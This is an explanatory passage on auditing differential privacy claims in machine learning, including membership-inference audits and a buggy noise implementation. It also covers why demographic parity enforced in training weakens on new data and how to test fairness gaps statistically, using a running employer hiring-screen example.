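The employer can add up the privacy loss from its trial runs, as in the earlier example of five screens, or tune on public data. Zamani and colleagues apply a similar rule to early stopping, in which a developer ends training once results stop improving. The decision to stop adds no leakage only if it relies on results that the accounting already includes. They also warn that publishing validation scores or results by group without counting them can invalidate the accounting. Their budgets measure average information leakage and are not differential privacy budgets, but the same reasoning applies to differential privacy because each further look at the records can reveal more about them.

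### Test subjects, users and the employer itself

The guarantee does not protect the 2,400 people in the employer's held-out test data, because their records were never part of the training data. Publishing the demographic parity check can therefore reveal information about them. Suppose the employer reports that the screen selected 120 of 400 people in group B. One of the 400 then asks the employer to delete their data, and the employer corrects the figure to 119 of 399. Anyone who knows who made the request now knows that the screen selected that person.

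An audit report like this is a separate release about the people in the audit, so it needs its own privacy budget. If the employer treats group sizes as public and wants to hide only who was selected, it can add noise to the two counts. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise has a standard deviation of 9.7 people, as in the earlier example of criminal convictions. That is about half a percentage point in group A's selection rate and 2.4 points in group B's. A regulator who allows a gap of five points would find 2.4 points of noise uncomfortably large. Noise distorts the results of small groups most. In NIST's announcement of the final guidelines, their co-author Gary Howarth says that small groups tend to stand out more and may need more noise.

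The guarantee also doesn't cover people who apply after the employer starts using the screen. The employer receives their full applications and can store or share them. If the employer later retrains the screen on those applications, these applicants need a new guarantee.

Even the 20,000 past applicants have no protection against the employer, which holds their original files. Near and colleagues call this the central model, in which people have to trust whoever collects the data. A thief who copies the files can read them without attacking the screen. In the local model, each person adds noise to their data before handing it over, as in the survey with coin flips. People then don't have to trust the collector, but the results are much less accurate, and developers rarely use the local model for machine learning.

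### What a single model cannot show

Nobody can prove from a finished model alone that its training was private, and a single output may not reveal even an obvious fault. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, give the extreme example of a procedure that publishes its entire dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, an investigator who sees one output will usually see an empty one, just as if the procedure never published anything. Even the best possible guesser would then be right about who was in the data only 50.5% of the time, averaged over all possible outputs.

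Running the procedure many times would expose this fault, but it would not prove that a procedure is private, because the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and an investigator can try only a few. A privacy audit therefore looks for a lower bound on ε and compares it with the upper bound from the proof.

### How an audit exposed a faulty program

An auditor first chooses a dataset and one extra record, known as a canary. The auditor trains many models with the canary and many without it, then applies a membership test to each. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the canary that the test correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the others that it wrongly picks out. These rates concern membership in the training data and have nothing to do with suitability for a job. If V in the definition is the set of models that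 the test picks out, then TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and so

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this inequality to check a training method called Backpropagation Clipping. The method's published code produced a model that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵. This result was about thirty times better than the state of the art at the time.

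Tramèr and colleagues made the canary by giving an image of a digit the wrong label and adding a checkerboard pattern in one corner. A model trained on the canary is more likely to reproduce the wrong label, so they classified a model as trained on it if the model's error on the canary was below 2.64. They trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without, and classified 4,922 of the first set and 174 of the second as trained on it, a ratio of about 28. With ε = 0.21, the ratio should have been at most about 1.23.

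Chance could have affected these counts, so they calculated bounds on the true rates. The true positive rate was almost certainly above 4.49% and the false positive rate below 0.274%, which gives ε > 2.79. An auditor can also fix ε at its claimed value and find a lower bound for δ, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains. With ε = 0.21, the same rates put δ above 0.04, about 4,000 times the claimed value.

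The fault was in the code that set the noise. The program processed images in batches of 4,096 and averaged their errors, so each image's contribution was already divided by 4,096 before clipping. The code then divided the sensitivity by the batch size again, so it added 4,096 times too little noise. With the right amount of noise, the model was much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other software. They also point out that the length of a batch's total gradient can never exceed the batch size multiplied by the claimed sensitivity, and that checking this would have caught the mistake.

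The auditors trained far more models than the roughly 1,000 they needed to refute the privacy claim with 99% confidence. Training 1,000 would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. Backpropagation Clipping's developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise. Two of them, Near and Darais, later wrote the NIST guidelines, whose draft strongly recommends well-tested software libraries over custom code.

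The draft also describes faults that an attack on the finished model might never reveal. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small amount of noise can vanish when a program adds it to a very large number. If outsiders can send their own queries to a database, the time a query takes may reveal whether a certain person is in it. Established libraries can have faults too. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that testing only inputs and outputs works poorly for software that chains many components together, and proposes a "privacy debugger" that also checks what happens inside the program.

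### Audits with one training run

Few developers can afford to train a large model a thousand times. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) introduced a way to audit privacy with a single run by using many canaries. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains one model, and scores each canary on how likely it is to have been included. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may decline to guess about the rest.

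Under a pure guarantee with ε = 1, anyone who starts from even odds, including the auditor, has at most a 73% chance of correctly guessing whether a record was in the training data. If the auditor gets 80 of 100 guesses right, ε is at least 0.96 with 95% confidence, which is consistent with a claim of ε = 1. If 90 are right, ε is at least 1.6 with the same confidence, which contradicts the claim.

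This method rarely reports a lower bound above the true ε, but Keinan and colleagues prove that for some procedures its bound will always fall short of the true ε. One is the earlier procedure that publishes a random person's file, which exposes that person completely but doesn't help the auditor guess about the other canaries. Another would publish only whether the number of applicants with a criminal conviction is odd or even. An attacker who knows every other record can work out the last one with certainty, but an auditor who has flipped a coin for every record knows too little about the others to do better than chance. Neural networks have a milder form of the same problem, because the effects of many canaries interfere with each other.

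Sometimes the model is already public, and nobody randomly chose which records to include in its training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) compares records that were in the training data with others that were not, and likens this to an observational study, whereas earlier audits resemble randomised trials. The two sets may differ for other reasons. If an auditor compared the employer's past applicants with this year's, the test might only be detecting newer job titles. The method tries to correct for such differences, so its results also depend on how well the correction works.

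### The gap between tested and proven values

The results of an audit depend on what the auditor can see and do. A black-box auditor can only add records to the training data and examine the final model. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a white-box auditor as one who sees the model and its gradients throughout training and can insert arbitrary gradients. Proofs for the standard training method assume an attacker who sees every step, so white-box audits are the fairer test of whether the proven ε is too high.

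*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), a white-box audit that needs only one training run, found lower bounds of 63% to 84% of the proven ε, with 95% confidence. It got better results from 100 canaries than competing methods did from nearly 2,500. It also detected errors that its developers deliberately put into the code, such as noise set for half the clipping threshold the program actually used. Audits with many training runs can get even closer to the proven ε. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier audits, including some that used only the final model, came within about 30% of the proven value.

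Some of these published figures are probably too high. An auditor has to choose a threshold for the membership test, and many have tried several and reported the one with the best result. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, point out that this can make chance results look like evidence. Without a correction, the audits they re-examined gave lower bounds above the proven ε up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave lower bounds 5% to 93% smaller. The work they list as apparently uncorrected includes some audits that rely only on the final model.

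An auditor who tries 20 thresholds can still get 95% confidence by requiring 99.75% confidence for each, or by choosing the threshold on one set of models and measuring the error rates on another. Tramèr and colleagues picked their canary and threshold in preliminary experiments and discarded those models before measuring error rates, so this criticism doesn't affect their finding.

A low result is harder to interpret. Modi and colleagues modified the standard method to score the training records with the current private model and leave out those that look most unusual. They prove that ε stays the same. The filter reliably removed canaries of the usual kind, and audits of the modified method gave lower bounds close to zero, with little loss of accuracy. Either the true ε is much lower than anyone can prove, or existing tests fail to detect what still leaks. Modi and colleagues leave both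 possibilities open, and say that their measure shows resistance to current attacks but does not guarantee protection against all attacks. An applicant would be unwise to rely on the near-zero figure, since the next audit could raise it.

### Comparing claims

In their draft, Near and colleagues arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid. From top to bottom, the parts are ε, the unit of privacy, the correctness of the software and the security of the data, who has to be trusted, and the decision to collect the data at all. Each part depends on those beneath it, so an evaluator has to examine them all. They present this as a first step towards standards and certification, and say a standard should include audits of the software.

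Two values of ε are comparable only if the unit of privacy and δ are the same. The draft illustrates this with a single zCDP guarantee of 0.1, which converts to ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² and to ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. The protection is identical, but a vendor could advertise the lower number. The draft therefore advises developers to publish the original parameters so that others can convert them.

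### Whether a large ε means much

Near and colleagues describe ε of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases, but add that many organisations have used values between 1 and 20. They cite attacks on Apple's system for collecting user data as evidence that values near 20 do not always give meaningful privacy, and they warn that weak guarantees can become "privacy theater". Modi and colleagues call the worst-case implications of ε = 8 dubious. They had hoped that the proofs were too pessimistic, but the near-tight audits of the standard method give little support for that.

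One argument for accepting a larger ε is that a developer who cannot make a useful model at ε = 1 may otherwise train with no guarantee at all. Even at ε = 8, the proof covers every record and every future attack, which no audit can do. Real attackers also tend to have much less access than the proof assumes. Many can only send queries to the final model, and few know every other record in the data. Near and colleagues accept that larger values may still provide meaningful privacy in some situations.

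Part of the disagreement comes from reading ε as a measure of how often attacks typically succeed. It mostly describes rare, unusually revealing outputs, so an audit can confirm a high ε even when most attacks on the model would fail. By Gomez and colleagues' bell-curve comparison, the best attacker on their image classifier with ε = 8 would guess right about 78% of the time from even odds, compared with 55% for the employer's screen at ε = 1 and 50% for a coin flip. The guarantee at ε = 8 does limit the attacker, but few people would call it strong protection for a medical record.

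A proven ε of 8 is therefore worth having, but a developer who reports it should also report the error rates of the best possible attack and the unit of privacy. A guarantee with a smaller ε can be weaker if it covers a smaller unit. For someone with 20 records in the data, a pure guarantee of ε = 1 for each record adds up to ε = 20, which is weaker than a pure guarantee of ε = 8 for everything the person contributed.

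## Why parity achieved in training weakens on new samples from the same population

A model trained only for accuracy tends to reproduce any difference in selection rates between groups in its training data, so a developer who wants demographic parity usually has to enforce it by reducing the gap on the available records until it meets a target. The gap is often larger on new samples from the same population.

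### Three places to enforce parity

The developer can alter the data before training, for example by giving more weight to successful applicants from group B or by re-encoding each record so that it reveals little about group membership. Models trained on the altered data tend to have smaller gaps, but the developer doesn't directly control how small.

Another option is to change the training objective. Instead of minimising the model's error alone, the program minimises

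error + λ · gap,

where a larger λ puts more weight on parity. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, which a count of yes-or-no decisions does not. Many methods therefore penalise a substitute, such as the difference between the groups' average scores. The substitute can mislead. If everyone in group A scores 40, while half of group B scores 0 and the other half 80, the averages are equal, but a cut-off of 50 selects nobody from group A and half of group B.

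The developer can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the decision thresholds. Suppose the employer's 20,000 past applicants include 16,700 people in group A and 3,300 in group B, and an early version of the screen gives each a score from 0 to 100. With a cut-off of 60 for everyone, it selects 5,010 people from group A (30%) and 726 from group B (22%), a gap of eight percentage points. To select 30% of group B, the employer needs 990 people. It ranks the group's applicants by score, finds that the 990th scored 54, and makes 54 the cut-off for group B. This adds 264 people and closes the gap.

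Setting a different cut-off score for each group is simple and works with any model that produces scores, but the employer has to know each new applicant's group. It can also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

### A gap of zero for 20,000 people

Exactly 30% of the 3,300 people in group B whom the employer used to choose the cut-off scored at least 54. Among everyone in group B who might apply, the share is probably close to 30%, but not equal to it. The sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points for group B and about 0.35 for group A, so when the measured gap between the groups is zero, the true gap is typically about 0.7 points. At a firm with a tenth as many applicants, it would be about 2.2 points.

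This calculation assumes that the screen scores the 3,300 people as it would score new applicants. If they were also in its training data, it may have memorised some of them. Suppose the employer closes the eight-point gap with a penalty during training instead of a second cut-off. The screen can select the extra 264 people by changing a general rule, such as how heavily it penalises gaps between jobs, and new applicants will benefit too. But a large enough model can also learn to recognise those 264 people by unusual combinations of schools and dates. The training gap is zero either way, but in the second case the gap among new applicants is still eight points.

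That is an extreme case of fairness overfitting, in which the parity gap is smaller on the training data than in the population the data came from. Adjusting two cut-offs is much less likely to cause overfitting, because two numbers cannot store the details of hundreds of people.

### Why a limit fails half the time

Developers often set a limit on the gap between groups instead of requiring zero. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, for example, compares groups by the ratio of their selection rates. If the screen selects 30% of group A, it should select at least 24% of group B. In *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) prove that a model trained to meet such a limit on a large sample has only about a 50% chance of meeting it in the population.

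Reducing the gap usually lowers accuracy, so training reduces it only as far as the limit requires. The measured gap ends up at the limit, and sampling error is about equally likely to put the true gap above or below it. The proof applies when the limit restricts the model and the sample grows while the model's size stays fixed. Xue and colleagues confirmed the result on Adult, a standard dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, by training a simple model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They tried limits of one to five percentage points on the gap between men and women, with 100 repetitions. About half the models exceeded the limit on new records.

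The remedy is to train to a stricter limit. For a 95% chance of success, the developer requires

measured gap + 1.645 × standard error ≤ limit.

With a limit of five points, the employer's standard error is about 0.8 points, so the employer should aim for a training gap of about 3.6. Xue and colleagues use a nearly equivalent rule that is easier to optimise. It requires the limit to hold under every slight reweighting of the training records. In their experiment, models trained with this rule stayed within the limit as often as intended. Compared with the usual method, a 95% chance of staying within the limit raised the error rate by about two percentage points.

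An employer with many groups needs more caution, because if it sets ten limits, each with an independent 95% chance of holding, all ten will hold only about 60% of the time.

### Experiments with neural networks

The margin allows for sampling error in a fairly simple model, but a neural network can also memorise its training data. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the combined effect of sampling error and memorisation on Adult and on COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records used to predict who will reoffend within two years. For each training size n, they drew 21 sets of 2n records and split each set 50 times into training and test halves, so each point on their graphs summarises 1,050 training runs.

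One study compared ordinary training with three methods that add a parity penalty. DiffDP penalises the difference between the groups' average predictions. HSIC and Prejudice Remover penalise two different measures of statistical dependence between predictions and group membership. On COMPAS, with gender as the group, all four methods had larger parity gaps on test data than on training data, especially when there were few training records. Some of the fairness methods slightly reduced this increase from training to test data, but others made it larger, in certain cases double that of ordinary training.

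A fairness method can overfit more than ordinary training and still leave new people with a smaller gap. Suppose ordinary training gives a gap of 10 points on the training data and 11 on the test data, while a fairness method gives 1 and 3. The fairness method overfits twice as much, since its gap grows by 2 points instead of 1, but new applicants face a gap of about 3 points rather than 11. Reporting the fairness method's gap as 1 point would be a mistake, because that figure describes only the training data.

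### What determines the difference

Zamani and colleagues give a formula for how large the difference can be on average:

E |population gap − training gap| ≤ (1/p₀ + 1/p₁) · √((κ + log 2) / (2n)).

Here n is the number of training records, and p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the population. The expectation E averages over repeated draws of the training data, so a model trained on a single draw can do worse.

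The remaining term, κ, is an upper limit on the mutual information between the model and the features and group labels in the training data. Mutual information measures how much, on average, someone who sees the model learns about those records. It is given here in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If a developer uses the data only to choose among 22,000 models that were fixed in advance, κ is at most 10, because the natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10. A network that memorises hundreds of applicants has a much higher κ. The definitions of κ and the parity gap don't include true outcomes.

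The proof starts with a model chosen without looking at the data. The model's selection rates in the sample differ from its rates in the population only through sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof then allows the model to depend on the sample, and κ limits how much this dependence can increase the error. The log 2 appears because the bound covers errors in both directions.

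The table gives the bound for 20,000 records, in percentage points.

| κ | Groups of equal size | Group B is 16.5% | Group B is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 11.9 | 34.4 |
| 100 | 20.1 | 36.4 | over 100 |

When one group is small, more records are needed because each member has a large effect on the group's selection rate. Selecting one more of the employer's 3,300 group B applicants raises that group's rate about five times as much as selecting one more of the 16,700 in group A. A model can therefore close a gap in training by memorising relatively few people from the small group. At κ = 10, the employer would need about 113,000 records to keep the bound below five points, compared with about 34,000 if the groups were equal in size.

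However, the bound is very loose. Suppose the employer uses 20,000 fresh records to choose one of 100 possible cut-offs for each group. That makes 10,000 combinations, so κ is at most 9.2 and the bound is 11.4 points, while the typical error calculated earlier was 0.7 points. The bound also exaggerates the effect of group size. Reducing group B from 16.5% to 5% of the sample multiplies the bound by 2.9, but multiplies the sampling error in that group's selection rate by only 1.8.

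The formula calculates the training gap from each group's known share of the population. Using sample counts instead adds a little more error. The formula also applies only to the population that supplied the training records, so it does not cover next year's applicants if they differ from past ones.

### What the bound adds to a test

For a finished model, measuring the gap on held-out test data is simpler and usually far more precise. This measurement does not require κ, because the test records played no part in training. κ is also hard to find because it depends on all the models the training procedure might have produced from different samples, so a developer cannot determine it from one model.

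Laakom and colleagues had already derived a bound of almost the same form, without the log 2, and acknowledged that it can be hard to compute and too loose to be useful. They also derived tighter bounds, which followed the measured differences well in their experiments. But estimating these bounds takes many training runs on records split into training and test halves, and the same runs measure fairness overfitting directly.

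The bounds are more useful for deciding how to train. According to them, a developer can reduce fairness overfitting by collecting more records, collecting more from the small group, or limiting what the model retains about individuals, for example through differentially private training.

Choosing among trial models adds to κ, much as it adds to privacy loss. If the employer saves 50 versions of the screen during training and keeps the one with the smallest training gap, the bound still holds as long as κ includes the information revealed at every step that influenced the choice.

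A model can reveal almost nothing about who belongs to which group and still have a high κ, because it can memorise everything else about the applicants. Its training gap will then be unreliable. If κ is low, the gap measured in training will be close to the true one, though both may be large.

### Balanced batches

Laakom and colleagues concluded from their bound that balancing the groups should help, and tested this by drawing half of every training batch from each group. The employer's batches of 200 would then contain 100 people from group B instead of about 33. The table shows the gap on test data, in percentage points, with gender as the group.

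| Dataset and number of training records | Method | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 2,500 | DiffDP | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| COMPAS, 2,500 | HSIC | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| COMPAS, 2,500 | Prejudice Remover | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| Adult, 20,000 | DiffDP | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Adult, 20,000 | HSIC | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Adult, 20,000 | Prejudice Remover | 2.6 | 0.7 |

Laakom and colleagues describe the improvement as an order of magnitude, but only two of these six rows show an improvement of that size. Still, balancing reduced the gap in all six, and it is easy to implement.

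Balanced batches may help for a different reason than the one given. They reuse the same people from the small group more often but add no new ones, so the group sizes in the bound stay the same. Fairness overfitting should also shrink as the training data grows, yet with ordinary batches HSIC's test gap on COMPAS stayed at about ten points from 250 records to 2,500. Much of that gap was probably present in training too. Balanced batches more likely help by making the penalty itself work better. With 33 people from group B in a batch, the measured gap is off by about nine points in a typical step, so the penalty often pushes the model in the wrong direction. With 100 from each group, the error falls to about 6.5 points.

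To balance the groups, the employer would also have to use each group B record about three times as often, which would weaken those applicants' privacy unless the employer added more noise.

### A separate dataset for the constraint

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues stated the general problem earlier, in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018). They asked whether a classifier trained to reach 80% parity on its training data would still reach it later, and answered "not quite." They propose fitting the model on one set of records and enforcing parity on another.

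The program fits the parameters to the first set, using the current value of λ, the weight on parity. It then measures the gap on the second set, raising λ if the gap is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. It repeats these steps until the results settle. Memorising people in the first set no longer helps the model meet the limit, because the program checks the limit on different people. The second set influences the model only through λ, or through a few such weights if there are several limits. Cotter and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error that depends on the number of limits and the size of the second set, but not on the size of the model.

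The idea extends 2017 work by Blake Woodworth and others, who trained a complicated model for equalized odds and then fitted a simple correction on separate data. The employer could similarly choose its two cut-offs using applicants who were not in the training data.

Cotter and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, splitting the training records in half. The comparison models used all the records for both purposes. On Adult, they required the selection rates of women, men, Black people and White people each to be at least 80% of the overall rate. Averaged over 100 splits, the method reduced the worst group's shortfall on test data from 1.1 percentage points to 0.5 but raised the error rate from 15.6% to 16.9%. On COMPAS, where the limit applied to true positive rates, it reduced the violation from 3.8 points to 0.4 and raised the error rate from 35.3% to 37.8%. On a Google dataset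 of business listings, it produced almost no improvement.

The experiments used larger networks than these tasks needed, so that overfitting would be visible. They also used simplified versions of the algorithms, for which the proofs do not hold. The versions with proofs produce a classifier that picks at random among several models each time it makes a decision, so two identical applicants could get different answers.

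A second dataset reduces the effect of memorisation, but the program still targets the limit exactly on that dataset, so sampling error can push the true gap over it. Xue and colleagues point out that such approaches do not let the developer precisely control the probability of exceeding the limit. A developer who needs a high chance of staying within it should also set the target below the limit by some margin.

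### Methods that can decline to return a model

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* goes further by testing its result before releasing it. The user sets a maximum gap and a confidence level, such as five points and 90%. The algorithm returns either a re-encoding of the data that passes the test or "No Solution Found".

The algorithm first splits the records into a large part and a small part. On the large part, it builds a re-encoding that it predicts will pass the final test, then trains an adversary, a model that predicts each person's group from the re-encoded data. The adversary represents the worst case because, of all the models that could be built on the re-encoding, the one that best predicts group membership has the largest parity gap. Finally, the algorithm runs the adversary on the small part and calculates an upper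 confidence limit for the adversary's parity gap. If this limit is within the user's maximum, the algorithm returns the re-encoding.

If the re-encoding fails, the algorithm does not try another on the same test records. At 90% confidence, an unfair re-encoding has up to a 10% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tested 20 unfair re-encodings independently, the chance of at least one passing could be as high as 88%.

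The guarantee covers all runs of the algorithm and counts "No Solution Found" as a success. An algorithm that returned no solution 80% of the time could be wrong in half of its other runs and still meet the guarantee. This hardly mattered in the published experiments, on Adult and two other datasets, because the algorithm returned a re-encoding at least 90% of the time. It also kept the gap within the chosen maximum in at least 90% of trials. Several of the six competing methods met the maximum on the validation data used to tune them, then often exceeded it on test data. But each result is based on only 20 trials, and 18 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 68%.

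The employer might find the method too demanding. In the experiments, the small part was 10% of the training records, which for the employer would include about 330 people from group B. The test pairs each of them with someone from group A. Even if the adversary picked out exactly 30% of both groups, the upper confidence limit would be about 5.9 points, so the algorithm would fail the test if the maximum were five. With a third of the records set aside, the limit would be about 3.2 points above the measured gap, so a small gap could pass.

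The guarantee rests on three assumptions. First, the records are independent draws from one population. Second, the sample is large enough that the average difference between pairs approximately follows a bell curve. A more cautious formula could replace this assumption, but it would give wider limits. Third, the adversary is the best possible one. The algorithm can only train a good one, so if someone later builds a better guesser of group membership, its gap could exceed the guaranteed maximum. Changes in the true outcomes that later models predict do not affect the guarantee, because the parity gap does not use those outcomes, but the guarantee does not cover changes in the applicants' features or in the mix of groups.

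## What a parity gap measured on test data establishes

A parity gap measured on held-out test data is free of fairness overfitting, but it still has sampling error, because a different set of 2,400 applicants would have given a somewhat different gap. In the first example, both groups had a selection rate of 30%. Suppose instead that the screen selects 570 of the 2,000 people in group A (28.5%) and 102 of the 400 in group B (25.5%). The measured gap is 3.0 percentage points, and the employer wants to promise a regulator that the true gap is below five points.

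### A margin of nearly five points

The standard error (SE) is the typical difference between the measured gap and the true one. With r for a group's selection rate and n for the number of people tested,

SE = √( r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B ).

The standard error for the employer's test is 2.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, so it runs from −1.7 to 7.7 points. A negative gap means the screen favours group B. If the employer repeated the test on many fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

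Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Testing another 2,000 people from group A would reduce the standard error only to 2.3 points, whereas another 400 from group B would reduce it to 1.8.

The interval applies only to the screen that was tested. If the employer retrains the screen every quarter, each version will have its own gap, and the interval won't apply to the later ones. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, propose measuring a property of the data instead. They estimate how likely a person with given characteristics is to have a positive outcome in the records, then compare the average probability in the two groups. If the difference is large, any accurate model trained on such records may also have a large gap. But an audit of a single screen should use the interval for that screen. Rudoler and colleagues cite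 research on insurance pricing in which auditors allowed for the wrong source of variation and got wider intervals that obscured discrimination.

### Finding no disparity and establishing a limit

A statistical test that finds no disparity does not prove that the gap is small, though people often treat it as proof. Such a test starts from the assumption that there is no gap, while showing that the gap is small requires evidence against the assumption that it is large.

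| | Is there a disparity? | Is the gap below five points? |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption until the data contradict it | The true gap is zero | The true gap is at least five points |
| Evidence that would contradict it | A 95% interval that excludes zero | A one-sided 95% upper bound below five points |
| The employer's result | −1.7 to 7.7 points | 7.0 points |
| Conclusion | No disparity found | Limit not established |

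If the true gap were zero, a measured gap of at least three points in either direction would still occur about 21% of the time. Statisticians usually want this figure, the p-value, to be below 5% before they report a disparity. But if the true gap were five points, a test of this size would fail to detect it more than 40% of the time. An employer that only has to avoid evidence of a disparity can make such evidence less likely by testing fewer people.

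The upper bound in the table is the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors. A five-point limit also rules out a five-point gap in group B's favour, but the matching lower bound is −1.0, so the employer has already excluded that. To bring the upper bound down to a limit L, it needs

n_B ≥ r_B(1 − r_B) / [ ((L − gap)/1.645)² − r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A ].

With the same rates and the same 2,000 people from group A, this comes to about 4,100 people from group B, ten times as many as the employer tested. Enlarging both groups to about 2,700 people each would also be enough, and would take roughly 800 fewer people in total.

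Even these numbers are too low, because they assume the larger test will measure the same gap. If the true gap is three points, the measured gap is about equally likely to be above or below three, so the test would establish the limit only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the employer would need about 6,100 people from each group. With only 2,000 from group A, no number of people from group B would be enough.

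### Groups too small for a bell curve

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, criticise the common practice of comparing every group's measured gap with the same threshold, whatever the group's size. They measure the gap between each group and everyone outside it, and report a violation of parity when the interval for that gap excludes zero. They prove that in large samples the measured gap follows a bell curve around the true gap. For two groups, their standard error is the same as the one above.

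The bell-curve approximation can mislead when a group is small. Suppose the 400 people in group B include 12 women over 60, and the screen selects one of them. Under the approximation, the interval for the gap between their selection rate and everyone else's runs from 4 to 36 points. It excludes zero, which suggests a disparity. But if these women had the same 28% chance as other applicants, the screen would still select one or none of them about 11% of the time.

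For such groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method. They treat every selection rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, then update on the test results. They then draw many pairs of plausible rates, calculate the gap for each pair, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps. For the 12 women, this range runs from 8 points in their favour to 26 points against them. Because the range includes zero, the method finds no disparity. Ferrara and colleagues use this method whenever fewer than 30 people, inside or outside the group, were selected or rejected.

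Some groups are so small that no result could reveal a disadvantage. If the screen selects nobody from a group of n people, the Bayesian method puts the upper limit on the group's true selection rate at

1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1)).

When a model rejects 90% of people overall, the method can detect a disadvantage only if this limit is below 10%. Even if the model rejects every member of a group, the group must have at least 35 members, which is the minimum Ferrara and colleagues give. A model could therefore reject all 34 members of a group without the test detecting unfair treatment. The employer's screen rejects only 72% of applicants, so a group of 11 would be enough if the screen rejected them all.

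They tried both methods on COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and Adult (census records), using 20 random splits into training and test data. For comparison, they applied a fixed threshold of ten points. In one small COMPAS group, the gap exceeded the threshold in about half the splits, but the test consistently found too little evidence of a violation. In a large Adult group, the gap was under ten points but clearly not zero, so only the test detected it.

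Their definition of a violation still answers only the first of the employer's two questions. With 200,000 people in each group, a gap of 0.3 points would count as a violation, even though few regulators would care. An auditor needs a tolerance as well as a test, and should report the whole interval so that readers can compare it with their own tolerances.

### Intervals from reweighted records

A newer method, empirical likelihood, avoids assuming a bell curve for the individual measurements and doesn't need a separate formula for the standard error. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, apply it to many fairness measures. Every test record starts with the same weight. For each candidate value of the gap, the method looks for weights that would produce exactly that gap while staying as close to equal as possible, then calculates

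−2 · Σ ln(n · wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of record i and n the number of records. The result is zero if equal weights already produce the candidate gap, and grows as the weights become more uneven. For a single gap, the 95% interval contains every candidate that scores below 3.84. In the employer's test, a true gap of seven points scores 2.9 and stays in, while eight points scores 4.6 and drops out. The full interval runs from −1.8 to 7.6 points, almost the same as before. With hundreds of people in each group, the choice between these methods hardly matters.

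The difference can be larger for other measures. In simulations with 2,000 records, Tang and colleagues found that their nominal 95% regions contained the true values 93.7% to 95.1% of the time. Regions from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test records, did so 89.4% to 93.3% of the time. A simplified version of their method was also thousands of times faster than the bootstrap with two groups, though less accurate with ten. However, these simulations measured prediction errors on a continuous scale, so they are weak evidence about selection rates.

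They also compare each group with the overall selection rate, and state that an estimate of that rate can replace the true one without changing the test. This can't be right when the groups make up the whole sample, as groups A and B do, because group A's difference from the overall rate then determines group B's. There is only one independent comparison, but the test treats them as two, which raises the cut-off from 3.84 to 5.99. The employer's test would then flag a disparity only above about 5.9 points, rather than 4.7.

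The term "certificate of fairness" is a more serious problem. Tang and colleagues issue one whenever their test fails to find a disparity. The employer's screen would get a certificate, and so would a screen that selected 28.5% of group A and 7 of only 40 people (17.5%) from group B, a gap of 11 points. A certificate should rest on a test that starts from the assumption that the disparity is at least as large as a chosen tolerance, and their paper also includes a test of this kind.

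### Parity on each attribute but not on their combinations

A screen can have equal selection rates for groups A and B, and for women and men, while treating one combination very badly.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 600 of 2,000 (30%) |
| Group B | 10 of 200 (5%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Total | 360 of 1,200 (30%) | 360 of 1,200 (30%) | 720 of 2,400 (30%) |

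Michael Kearns and three co-authors called this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. They proposed limiting disparities across a large family of subgroups, such as all those that a simple rule can define using protected attributes. There may be too many to check one by one, so their auditor trains a model to search for the subgroup with the worst violation. They proved that this search is computationally intractable in the worst case, but found that ordinary learning algorithms do it reasonably well in practice.

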